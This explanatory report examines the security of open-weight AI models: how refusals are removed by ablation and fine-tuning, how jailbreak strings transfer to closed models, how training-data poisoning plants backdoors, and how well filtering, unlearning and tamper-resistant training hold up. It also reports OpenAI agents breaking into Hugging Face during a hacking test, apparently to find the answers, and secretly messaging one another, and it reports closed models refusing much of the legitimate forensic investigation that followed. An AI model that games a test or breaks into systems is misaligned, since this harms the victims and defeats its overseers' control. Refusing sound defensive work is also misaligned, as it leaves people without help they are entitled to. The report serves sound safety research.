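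This kind of exposure could plausibly decline in the way Hoepman and Jacobs described for software. Unlike someone who downloads a model to misuse it, the bank has good reason to install a better version or add its own filters.

### Where the comparison with software fails

A patch can remove a flaw because the flaw is separate from what the program is for. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, let strangers read a server's memory, and developers could fix it without changing the encryption that users needed. The dangerous part of an AI model, by contrast, is often an ability that its users value. A model that can find flaws in a program can help the program's owner repair them or help an intruder break in, and removing that ability would take it away from both.

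Refusals are meant to block the intruder while keeping the model's ability to help the owner, but both may make the same request, such as asking for working code that demonstrates a flaw. This is probably why GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but helped with exploit tasks that had no openly malicious purpose.

OpenBSD's old code had a limited number of flaws, so each fix left one fewer for attackers. Tampering with an open model, by contrast, doesn't get harder over time, because a method that removes the refusals from a set of weights today will still work on those weights in ten years. People will probably find easier methods in the meantime, so an old model's safeguards can weaken with age.

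Releasing a safer model does not fix or remove existing copies of the old one, and some people may prefer the old one because of its flaws. If many products rely on the same few models, a single flaw can spread widely and persist for years after the developer has corrected it in a newer version.

Finally, nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. Someone who opened the right OpenSSL file could see that the code failed to check a length, and could write a short fix for others to review. Kimi K3's weights contain no faulty line to find and correct. Researchers can look for patterns inside a model, and access to the weights helps them a great deal, but Bengio and colleagues found that developers had made little use of these methods in working products. Most scrutiny still consists of giving the model many inputs and watching what it does.

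This sort of testing can reveal a bad behaviour without revealing which weights cause it, so repairs are crude. The developer trains the model further, which may change a huge number of weights at once, and then has to test whether the problem has gone and whether new ones have appeared. Linus's law applies less here because even the person who found the problem usually can't say where it is.

Little may happen after researchers find a vulnerability. CBS News reported that researchers at Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Kimi K2.6, an earlier open model from Moonshot AI, until it produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. They told Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS reported the story.

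### Why exposure might still fall

One reasonable reply is that most people are honest and will upgrade because the newer model is better at their work, which also gives them its improved safeguards. This should reduce the exposure of businesses like the bank, though those that have fine-tuned an old version will have to repeat that work on the new one and may put it off. Upgrading does little about deliberate misuse, since the people responsible don't choose a model for its safeguards.

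Exposure can continue after an open model becomes obsolete. Few criminals would bother with a model from 2023 when better ones are free, but a model usually becomes obsolete because a more capable one has replaced it, and if the replacement is also open, the exposure moves to the new model. The old model also keeps its abilities, so it becomes harmless only if its targets improve. A hospital that hasn't patched the flaws the model can find is in as much danger from it as before. Some knowledge, such as how to make a poison, barely goes out of date.

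The most promising reply is that when researchers publish a weakness they find in an open model, every developer can train its next model to avoid it. Tse and colleagues suggest that such outside testing may eventually allow developers to release more capable models than would be prudent today. This could happen, but it depends on developers acting on what they learn. According to The Next Web, Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. After SaferAI and CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 would help with attacks, its successor still refused none of the exploit requests in *CyberDualEval*, though Z.ai may have intended this to help defenders. Better refusals also achieve little if people can remove them, unless researchers find a way to train models that resist tampering.

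None of these replies is equivalent to the patch. If misuse of open models declines, it will probably be because defenders have protected the targets. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, is optimistic about this because he argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks he is overstating it, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Their disagreement is largely about speed. Tse and colleagues similarly say that whether openness lowers the overall risk depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than open models gain abilities and attackers get hold of them.

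### How much faster would defences have to improve?

An example with invented numbers shows how much speed matters. Suppose a new model would at first lead to 10 incidents of misuse a month if its developer released the weights, and 3 if it kept the model closed. Suppose also that defences gradually improve, so that incidents in the closed case halve every six months, from 3 a month to 1.5 after six months and 0.75 after a year.

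If incidents start at a rate *S* and halve every *h* months, the rate after *t* months is *S* × 2^(−*t*/*h*). Adding this up over all future months gives

total incidents = *S* × *h* / ln 2

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. (The total is the same as if incidents continued at the starting rate for about 1.44 halving times and then stopped.) The closed model therefore leads to 3 × 6 / 0.69, or about 26 incidents in all.

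If openness did not help defences, the open model's total would be about 87. But supporters of openness expect it to speed up defences, because more people can study the model and use it to protect themselves. The total then depends on how much openness shortens the halving time.

| Halving time if open | Total incidents if open | Compared with 26 if closed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 87 | 61 more |
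| 3 months | 43 | 17 more |
| 1.8 months | 26 | equal |
| 1.5 months | 22 | 4 fewer |

Openness breaks even only if it cuts the halving time from 6 months to 1.8. To do better than that, it must speed up defence by a larger factor than it raises the starting exposure, which here is 10/3, or about 3.3. The two effects cancel exactly in Anderson's idealised symmetry result, but there's no comparable reason to expect that here.

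In the case with a halving time of 3 months, misuse of the open model starts higher but falls faster, and after about ten months it drops below what it would have been for the closed model. From then on, the open model is the safer of the two. But by that point it has already led to about 21 extra incidents, and it will prevent only about 4 in all the time that follows, so it still leads to more incidents overall.

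The calculation assumes that misuse eventually falls to almost nothing, but it may level off above zero if old copies stay useful to a few people. In the last row of the table, openness prevents 4 incidents overall. If it also added one incident every two months indefinitely, the gain would be gone within nine months, and openness would from then on have caused more incidents than it prevented. Misuse of a closed model could also level off, in which case the long-run comparison depends on which model has the higher remaining rate of misuse.

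A more serious problem is that the sum treats incidents as interchangeable. If openness leads to twenty extra frauds this year and prevents thirty later, most people would accept that as a gain. But nothing that happened later could make up for an incident that killed millions of people. Defences also improve partly because people learn from earlier attacks, and they would learn from a catastrophe of that size too late. For models that could contribute to one, the early months matter far more than the table suggests, even if the long-run average is favourable.

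The condition becomes much easier to meet if someone else has already released an equally capable model. Attackers can use that one instead, so keeping the new model closed no longer holds misuse down to 3 incidents a month. If there would be 10 a month anyway and the new release raises this to 10.5, defences need to improve only 5% faster for openness to break even. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar point to Hall about national policy, arguing that restricting American developers won't keep capable models from malicious people once comparable ones are free elsewhere. Hall also reports that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

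Stoica's argument is strong when an equal model is already available, but it can't justify the first release at a new level of ability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out, so Z.ai could not have pointed to an equal open model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open models as a shared international concern because a release in one country affects all the others.

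The example also counts only misuse of the new model, but defenders may be able to use an open model against attacks that don't involve it. Suppose that hackers using other tools cause 200 incidents a month, and that the open model helps defenders prevent 1% of them, or 2 a month. That would offset the 17 extra incidents in the second row of the table in about nine months. A small reduction in a large existing problem could therefore outweigh a good deal of misuse, provided that defenders could not have got the same help from a closed model.

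## What have researchers and defenders gained from open models?

Open models improve security only if people use them to learn or do things they could not have managed with closed ones. The strongest argument that they do is that researchers anywhere can examine an open model's internals without the developer's permission, even to look for flaws that would embarrass it. They can check the company's claims, repeat one another's experiments and publish results that every developer can use. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk mostly about the dangers, Stephen Casper (2025) of MIT said that open models "enable a lot of safety research" and that the benefit was hard to overstate. Casper works on safeguards and often warns about misuse, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

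### What researchers can do only with the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can do more than prompt it (send it questions and read the answers). *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 that needed the weights. It identified eight ways of using a model, five of which were impossible without the weights. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its insides, were possible with closed models only to a limited extent. The eighth was prompting, which was almost all that researchers did with closed models.

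This shows that open weights allow more kinds of research, but not how much safer anyone became. Fine-tuning was the most common use, in 67% of the papers, and much of it was meant to make models better at subjects like chemistry or Chinese. Only 27% of the papers examined a model's internal workings, and not all of those were about safety.

Safety researchers value open models mainly for the chance to watch what happens inside a model as it answers. At each layer of its calculations, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. With the weights, researchers can record the activations, change some of them and see how the answer changes. Miller and colleagues describe a team in Singapore that examined Llama 2 and Mistral models this way and found a few layers critical to safe behaviour. After the team edited those layers, the models resisted jailbreaks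 better and still performed well on harmless requests.

Researchers can also test whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse requests that call for it. Prompting alone may not reveal the difference, but researchers can train the model a little further and see whether the ability returns. They have done this with "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous material. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could undo the effects of these methods.

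Some of this work is possible with closed models. The same update mentions a finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice about unrelated subjects. Researchers showed this in open models and also in GPT-4o, a closed model, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But the service that Miller and colleagues reviewed accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data and offered only a few settings. It reported a few measures of progress, and users could not see what had changed inside the model.

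The weights may be especially useful for finding back doors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular phrase sets off. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data planted a back door, regardless of the model's size. Prompting is a poor way to find one because the tester has to guess the phrase. Three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can make 125 trillion combinations, and trying a thousand every second would take nearly 4,000 years. With the weights, researchers can look for traces of the back door inside the model, though no method finds every one.

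Open models also give people more opportunities to plant back doors. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that open models are often modified and redistributed many times, and a single person along the way could add something harmful.

Finally, researchers who have the weights can repeat each other's work. Companies retire old versions of closed models, after which nobody can check findings about them. Miller and colleagues describe a team that tested GPT-4's mathematics through the ChatGPT website because it had no other access. The team didn't know exactly which version it was testing and couldn't control how random the answers were. A downloaded model stays the same unless its user changes it, which is very useful for science, though bad for security.

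### An attack that carried over to closed models

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* showed that work on open models could expose flaws in closed ones. The researchers used open models to produce short strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, made a model comply. They developed the strings on 25 requests, using up to four open models, and tested them on 388 requests.

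The strings often worked on closed models too, although the researchers had never seen those models' weights. By trying several strings, they got GPT-3.5 to comply with more than four-fifths of the requests. Claude 2 complied with about 2%. The researchers suspected that the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models partly because the open models they had used were trained on ChatGPT's answers.

They warned the main companies before publishing, and the companies blocked those particular strings, but people could still make new ones. Developers have since put more work into training models to resist such attacks. Bengio and colleagues found that prompt injection, a related kind of attack, succeeded slightly less often against newer models, though attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The figures came from the developers and covered models released between April 2024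 and July 2025. The jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that the problem is far from solved.

Closed models probably gained the most from the 2023 discovery, because their developers could respond at once for every user. Copies of the open models used to develop the strings stayed as vulnerable as before. But open models also put closed ones in more danger, because an attacker could develop an attack unobserved on an open model and then try it on a closed one.

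### One direction inside the model

A discovery the following year helped attackers more. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, treating each list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Moving the point in one particular direction made the model more likely to refuse. Removing that direction from the activations mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

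The result was striking because refusal training could have changed the models in many complicated ways. It suggested that developers were relying on something quite shallow, and it gave them a specific weakness to look for in their own models.

It also gave hobbyists a cheap way to remove refusals. They call the process "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", according to CBS News, which counted thousands of altered models with this label on Hugging Face.

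As in Peter Swire's account of software disclosure, who gained from the discovery depended on whether defenders could act on it. The developer of a closed model can look for the same weakness and train a replacement, and meanwhile outsiders don't have the access to the model's activations that they would need to exploit it. The developer of an open model can try to make the next one more resistant, but for existing copies of the 13 models, the discovery only made misuse easier.

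### Safety studies of DeepSeek R1

Researchers who study open models often have to use models weaker than the best closed ones. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, came much closer. Casper and colleagues give it as an example of a release that allowed independent safety research on a nearly leading model, citing two studies.

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for looking inside AI models, studied R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company trained a second network to pick out recurring patterns in R1's activations, which outsiders could not have done without the weights. Some of the patterns corresponded to recognisable steps in the reasoning, such as going back to correct a mistake. Goodfire published the second network for others to use.

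In the other study, Zhou and colleagues tested how R1 handled harmful requests. They found it considerably less safe than OpenAI's closed o3-mini, and its written reasoning raised more safety concerns than its final answers. They also found that a smaller model became less safe after being trained to imitate R1. These tests mainly required prompting, so DeepSeek could have allowed them without publishing the weights, as long as it showed users the full reasoning.

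Businesses that built products on R1 were the most likely to benefit, because they learned that they needed to filter the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Developers of later reasoning models, open or closed, could use the same warning. It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek changed its training in response.

### Who acts on the findings?

Bengio and colleagues wrote in their 2025 update that developers of closed models frequently adopt techniques and safety practices developed on open ones, and that open research often draws on improvements in closed systems. This is plausible but hard to check, because companies rarely explain exactly how they train their closed models.

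The clearest examples of adoption in Miller and colleagues' survey are efficiency techniques. In 2022, university researchers used GPT-2, an early open model, to demonstrate a method for processing long texts with less memory and computing. Other researchers widely adopted the method, and at least seven other papers in the survey used it. Safety techniques could spread in the same way, but developers have a weaker incentive to adopt them, because preventing misuse mostly protects other people, while making a model faster saves its developer money.

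There is little sign that developers of open models are adopting safety research consistently. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four testing standards that account for the particular risks of open release. They reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. The researchers chose the standards themselves, and some developers may have run tests that they didn't publish. Even so, the result counts against the argument that scrutiny of current open models will make future ones safer.

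Casper and colleagues add that there is still little research on safety tools made specifically for open models, although researchers have had access to such models for years. Access to the weights evidently isn't enough without funding and people who want to do the work. OpenSSL had a similar problem before the Heartbleed bug was discovered, because its code was public but the project had little funding and few maintainers.

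### How Hugging Face investigated the July attack

Defenders can benefit from an open model without waiting for its developer to improve it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a hacking test, apparently to look for the answers. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, published later that month. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. Most had failed, and the investigators had to work out which ones mattered.

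The investigators first tried Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Its AI agents reconstructed the order of events, identified which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days. The intruder had also split up and encrypted many of its commands, and Hugging Face deciphered most of them using open models, mainly GLM-5.2. OpenAI confirmed that this work had already begun when the two companies' security teams made contact.

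Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only the month before, so this benefit came almost immediately. People who expect openness to pay off through years of research might overlook benefits like this. It also didn't depend on anyone repairing the model's safeguards, and stronger refusals might have made GLM-5.2 less useful to the investigators. Keeping open weights off the internet would not have prevented the attack, because the intruder was running on OpenAI's own models.

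However, this is Hugging Face's own account of its success, and the company is not a neutral source. It also had the staff and hardware to run a large model, which a small hospital would lack. Without GLM-5.2, the investigators could presumably have reached similar conclusions by hand, but several days later. That delay could be serious during an attack, because an intruder who has stolen passwords can keep using them until investigators work out which ones to change.

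### Skill, computing and hostile readers

Scrutinising open models requires expertise and often expensive hardware. CSET warned in an earlier analysis that many people who could in principle study these models lack the computing power and data to do it properly. Most of the models in Miller and colleagues' survey had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and could probably run on one specialised chip or a small group of them. The largest open models are now far bigger. At one byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need at least 35 of those chips just to hold it in memory.

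But a few capable teams can study the models and publish their findings for everyone else, and many of these teams are at universities. Nearly 90% of the papers that Miller and colleagues studied had academic authors, and about half had authors from companies. Teams without much hardware can also study small models and hope that their findings apply to large ones. The 2023 attack shows that this can work, but Claude 2 resisted it, so researchers can't assume that their findings will transfer.

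A more worrying objection is that attackers read the same papers. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and the 2024 refusal study partly supports his view. Thousands of altered models followed it, while improvements in safeguards are much harder to identify. Part of this difference arises because people post altered models publicly, while a company that strengthens its model may never say which paper gave it the idea.

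Supporters of openness can reply that attackers would have found the weakness anyway. This is probably true of many weaknesses, since people with no access to the weights constantly find jailbreaks in closed models. Publication also stops developers from trusting a safeguard that doesn't work. If companies had kept believing that refusals were deeply built into the weights, they might have relied on those refusals and released more dangerous models. But a developer could learn the same thing from a private report, so this argument doesn't always require researchers to publish a working method.

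### Restricted access for researchers

Companies could let outsiders study closed models more closely without publishing the weights. Approved researchers might, for example, record a model's activations or fine-tune it themselves on the company's computers. The company could watch for misuse and fix any flaws the researchers found before announcing them. Researchers could also study the most advanced models, which Miller and colleagues note have been closed since GPT-2.

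An investigation prompted by the July attack is a good example of what outsiders can learn this way. ChinaTalk reports that two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published the independent investigation of OpenAI's agents on 26 August. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on the hacking test. Some found ways to leave each other messages and eventually reached the open internet. The models included a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so studying open models could not have revealed how these agents behaved.

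The weakness of restricted access is that the company controls it. Miller and colleagues point out that companies have reasons to keep access narrow, because a researcher who sees more of a model can learn more about how to copy it. A company may also prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it, and it can withdraw a model before anyone has repeated their work. With open weights, a graduate student can test an unpopular idea without convincing the company that it is worthwhile. For models that could do grave harm, restricted access may still be the better compromise, but it would need firmer guarantees than the company's goodwill.

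Defenders also need access quickly. The Record reports that after the attack OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a "trusted access program", which let it use OpenAI's leading models without the restrictive safety filters. This changed how a closed developer treated a defender, and it addresses much of Hugging Face's complaint about being locked out. However, using those models would still have meant sending the attacker's data and the stolen passwords outside Hugging Face's own machines. OpenAI also offered the access only after its own agents had broken in. Other companies would need approval before an attack, because they could hardly wait for it during one.

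## Can safeguards be built that survive release?

Open release would be much easier to defend if a model's safeguards stayed in place after someone downloaded the weights. People can remove ordinary refusals within minutes. To build more durable safeguards, researchers have tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data, removing dangerous knowledge after training, and training the model to resist later tampering. They judge these methods by their tamper resistance, which is how much effort, data and computing it takes to defeat a safeguard by tampering with the model.

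No safeguard can withstand unlimited effort, since somebody with enough data and computing power could train a dangerous model from scratch. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, and hope only to make it burdensome. Researchers usually measure the work in steps, where each step means running a batch of examples through the model and adjusting its weights slightly. A safeguard that fails after ten steps is nearly worthless, but one that forced the attacker to repeat much of the original training would be almost as good as a permanent one.

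### Filtering the training data

If developers filter a dangerous subject out of a model's training data, an attacker has to teach the model that subject, which should take far more work than getting it to stop refusing.

The strongest evidence for this comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for text related to biological threats. It works in three stages:

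1. An AI model goes through 24,453 specialist documents and lists their key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A simple program searches every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, which is a model trained to sort text, reads the remaining 8% and estimates how likely each document is to be dangerous. The developer discards those that score above a set limit.

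The keyword search takes little computing and leaves the classifier only a small share of the documents to check. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. For the models they tested, however, the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main part of training they relied on the keyword search alone and discarded everything it flagged, including a good deal of harmless science. They used the classifier in only one version of the filter, and only for the last phase of training.

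The researchers then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps, using 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long.

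That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models originally trained on. An attacker who used ten times as much text would still need only about 0.5% of the original amount. The models were also small and deliberately basic. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half the questions on a biology test correctly, where guessing would score a quarter.

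Filtering may work less well on larger models because they can learn more from the few documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues say that nobody knows whether larger models need stricter filtering. They also report that one form of filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and suspect that much depends on how the filtering is done. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well on narrow topics or on general tendencies such as being offensive. Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers, so the later one does not independently endorse the method, though it openly reports the method's failures.

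The filtered models had another serious weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues included the missing information in the prompt, the models could use it to answer questions. Anyone running an open model can supply such information by giving it a textbook or connecting it to a search engine.

Such a user still has to find the right text, which may be difficult. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for technical answers better than novices, so a model with no knowledge of a subject may also search badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

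### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering can't help once a model has learned the dangerous material, unless the developer retrains it from scratch. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from the finished model. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, then trains it further to do badly on the first set while preserving its performance on the second.

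Circuit breaking, one of the more successful methods, works on the model's activations, its internal lists of numbers. The developer records the activations that harmless and harmful text produce, then trains the model to keep those for harmless text close to the originals and to make those for harmful text orthogonal to the originals.

Two lists of numbers are orthogonal if multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results gives zero. For example, (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are orthogonal because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The same definition applies to real activations, which contain thousands of numbers. The new list retains little of the old one, so the model's later layers can't easily use it to produce a sensible answer.

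Such methods can work well until someone trains the model further, sometimes on fewer than 100 examples. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes to the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model.

Inventors of a safeguard usually report better results than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but outside teams have found that even the best defences fail within several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since a single step can use many examples. But inventors also have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for an attack that works.

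Another idea is to teach the model false information about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals receives wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training models on invented documents, but had trouble making it work at scale. False beliefs can also affect what a model says about related, harmless subjects.

### Training against a simulated attacker

In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm, checks how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

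The problem has two levels because the developer chooses the weights first and the attacker then changes them. Let *θ* stand for the weights that the developer releases. The attacker starts from *θ* and fine-tunes, which adds some total change *d*(*θ*):

attack(*θ*) = *θ* + *d*(*θ*)

The developer looks for the *θ* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

*a* × average of *L*₁(attack(*θ*)) + *b* × *L*₂(*θ*)

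*L*₁ and *L*₂ are losses, meaning numbers that training tries to reduce. *L*₁ is high when the attacked model has become useful for harm, and the developer averages it over many simulated attacks. *L*₂ is high when, before any attack, the model has become worse at ordinary text or its activations for that text have drifted from their original values. The constants *a* and *b* set how much each loss counts. If *b* were zero, the developer could thwart every attacker by filling the model with random numbers, even though this would make the model useless.

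Training starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, and each round then goes as follows:

1. The developer makes copies of the current model and fine-tunes them as different attackers might.
2. The developer works out which small change to each attacked copy's weights would have made that attack less successful.
3. The developer applies the average of those changes to the original weights, together with a change that protects ordinary abilities.

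In the third stage, TAR treats *d*(*θ*) as fixed and moves the original weights in whatever direction would have improved the attacked ones. This is a shortcut, because changing *θ* also changes what the attacker would do next. An exact calculation would have to follow that effect through every step of the attack, which may be impractical for a large model.

The choice of *L*₁ mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tried an obvious option, making the attacker's training error as large as possible, but the error shot up during the attacker's first few steps and soon came down again.

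They got better results on dangerous knowledge by making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next word. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each possible word. With four possible words, a model that gave one 97% and the others 1% each would have an entropy of about 0.17. A model that gave each 25% would have the maximum, about 1.39, and would do no better than guessing. With this version of *L*₁, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point.

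Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in its training. They assumed attackers had a limited budget, such as 500 steps, and measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They reported that TAR withstood hundreds of steps, far more than twelve earlier safeguards did at a similar level of general ability. They added some of the attacks after these broke earlier versions of TAR, which made the test more demanding but also means they developed the final version partly with those attacks in mind.

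Later tests were less favourable. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary of this and another re-test, TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, and the models it protected became less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues as finding that results can depend heavily on the settings an attacker chooses. A defence may therefore look strong because its testers chose poor settings for the attack.

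O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the other safeguards they tested. Those safeguards did not include TAR, which was expensive and delicate to run, but they did include a method the researchers describe as similar.

### What the newest benchmark found

Researchers had tested their defences with different attacks, data and measures, which made the results hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with *TamperBench*, a common set of tests. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some imitated a business harmlessly adapting a model, and others imitated a deliberate attack.

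For each model and each kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result, much as a persistent attacker would. They scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model could otherwise appear dangerous. One attack made an 8-billion-parameter model seem very harmful but also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers might have been of little practical use.

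All 21 models, including five with special defences, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. One of the five was the version of TAR that its inventors had released. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but even before any attack it also cut the score on the general test from about 45% to 18%, a drop large enough that few people would choose to use the model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from incorrect answers.

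Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Most made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. Two severely damaged the Llama models they were meant to protect, and the attacks still largely succeeded.

The defences worked better against a much weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned it for this attack, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, the same tuned defences left every model at 0.82 or higher.

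Larger models may be no safer. In a preliminary test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after the same kind of attack, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter relative. This may be partly because a more capable model gives better answers once it stops refusing. The researchers suggest a similar explanation for small Llama models, where instruction training improved the quality of harmful answers but left the refusal rate after tampering about the same.

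MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that, according to a recent preprint, no current approach withstands every tampering attack. The *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of the article doesn't name the preprint, but *TamperBench* (Hossain and colleagues) fits the description. If so, the claim needs qualifying, because *TamperBench* tested only defences meant to preserve refusals, and not data filtering, which has so far resisted tampering better.

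Even a model trained on filtered data can use dangerous text supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking could prevent this, but none of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering has worked best in biology, where a developer can remove specialised knowledge and still have a good general model. Programming is different because the skills needed to protect software overlap heavily with those needed to attack it. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

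Programmers need to know about mistakes like the missing length check that caused Heartbleed in OpenSSL to avoid making them, and reviewers need to know about them to spot them in other people's code. Attackers need the same knowledge to find vulnerable programs. A developer who removed every discussion of such errors from the training data would probably end up with a model that wrote unsafe code.

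The material is also widely available. Open-source projects publish their fixes, which show roughly where each flaw was and what was wrong. Textbooks explain how computers manage memory, and programmers discuss crashes on public forums. A filter could remove collections of finished exploits and manuals for criminals, but a model that had learned to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and test its guesses could probably put together much of the missing skill. Casper and colleagues ask more generally whether dangerous abilities can emerge from training data that looks harmless, and no good theory predicts when this happens.

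Unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, is complicated by the overlap between dangerous abilities and general ones. Tests of dangerous knowledge can hide this problem. Someone may forget the answers to multiple-choice questions about hacking and still be a superb programmer who can find security flaws, and the same is presumably true of a model.

Developers also have a strong commercial reason not to weaken a model's coding ability. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because it is highly valuable to honest customers but also helps with cyberattacks. A developer could filter out much of virology and lose only a few customers, but filtering out whatever makes a model good at finding software flaws would lose it a large part of its market, including the people who defend hospitals and banks.

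### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems, in five groups, in managing the risks of open models. They also checked what developers had said about each group in the technical reports for ten popular language models released in 2025. They chose the models based on Hugging Face downloads, with one model family from each organisation.

| Area | One of the open problems | Reports that mention it (of 10) |
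|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Can filtering limit skills that are closely tied to useful ones? | 6 |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Can a safeguard last without damaging the model? | 0 |
| Testing under tampering | Which attacks should a test include? | 1 |
| Technical forms of staged release | Can a developer safely withhold part of a model? | 0 |
| Tracing models | Can a hidden mark survive later changes to the weights? | 0 |

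Even the figure for training data is less encouraging than it looks. Two of the six reports, for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, gave the subject one to three sentences, and only IBM's gave it a separate section. Some reports described choosing safer data for the later stages of training, which may protect less against tampering than filtering data from the start. The reports for DeepSeek R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five areas. Only OpenAI reported testing its model under tampering, in a separate paper about gpt-oss.

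A developer may take precautions without writing about them, and Casper and colleagues say their survey is not a scorecard. Some companies, including Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, also publish separate filter models that can run alongside their main ones, though nobody has to use them. The survey is a year old, but the more recent review by Paskov and colleagues was no more encouraging.

Testing under tampering is perhaps the most urgent of these areas, because without it developers don't know what they are releasing. Most research covers only fine-tuning, though other changes, such as compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, can also weaken its safeguards. Researchers don't agree on whether to measure an attack in steps, tokens, computing or human effort. Hugging Face hosts a huge number of models, and testing them all this way would be very expensive.

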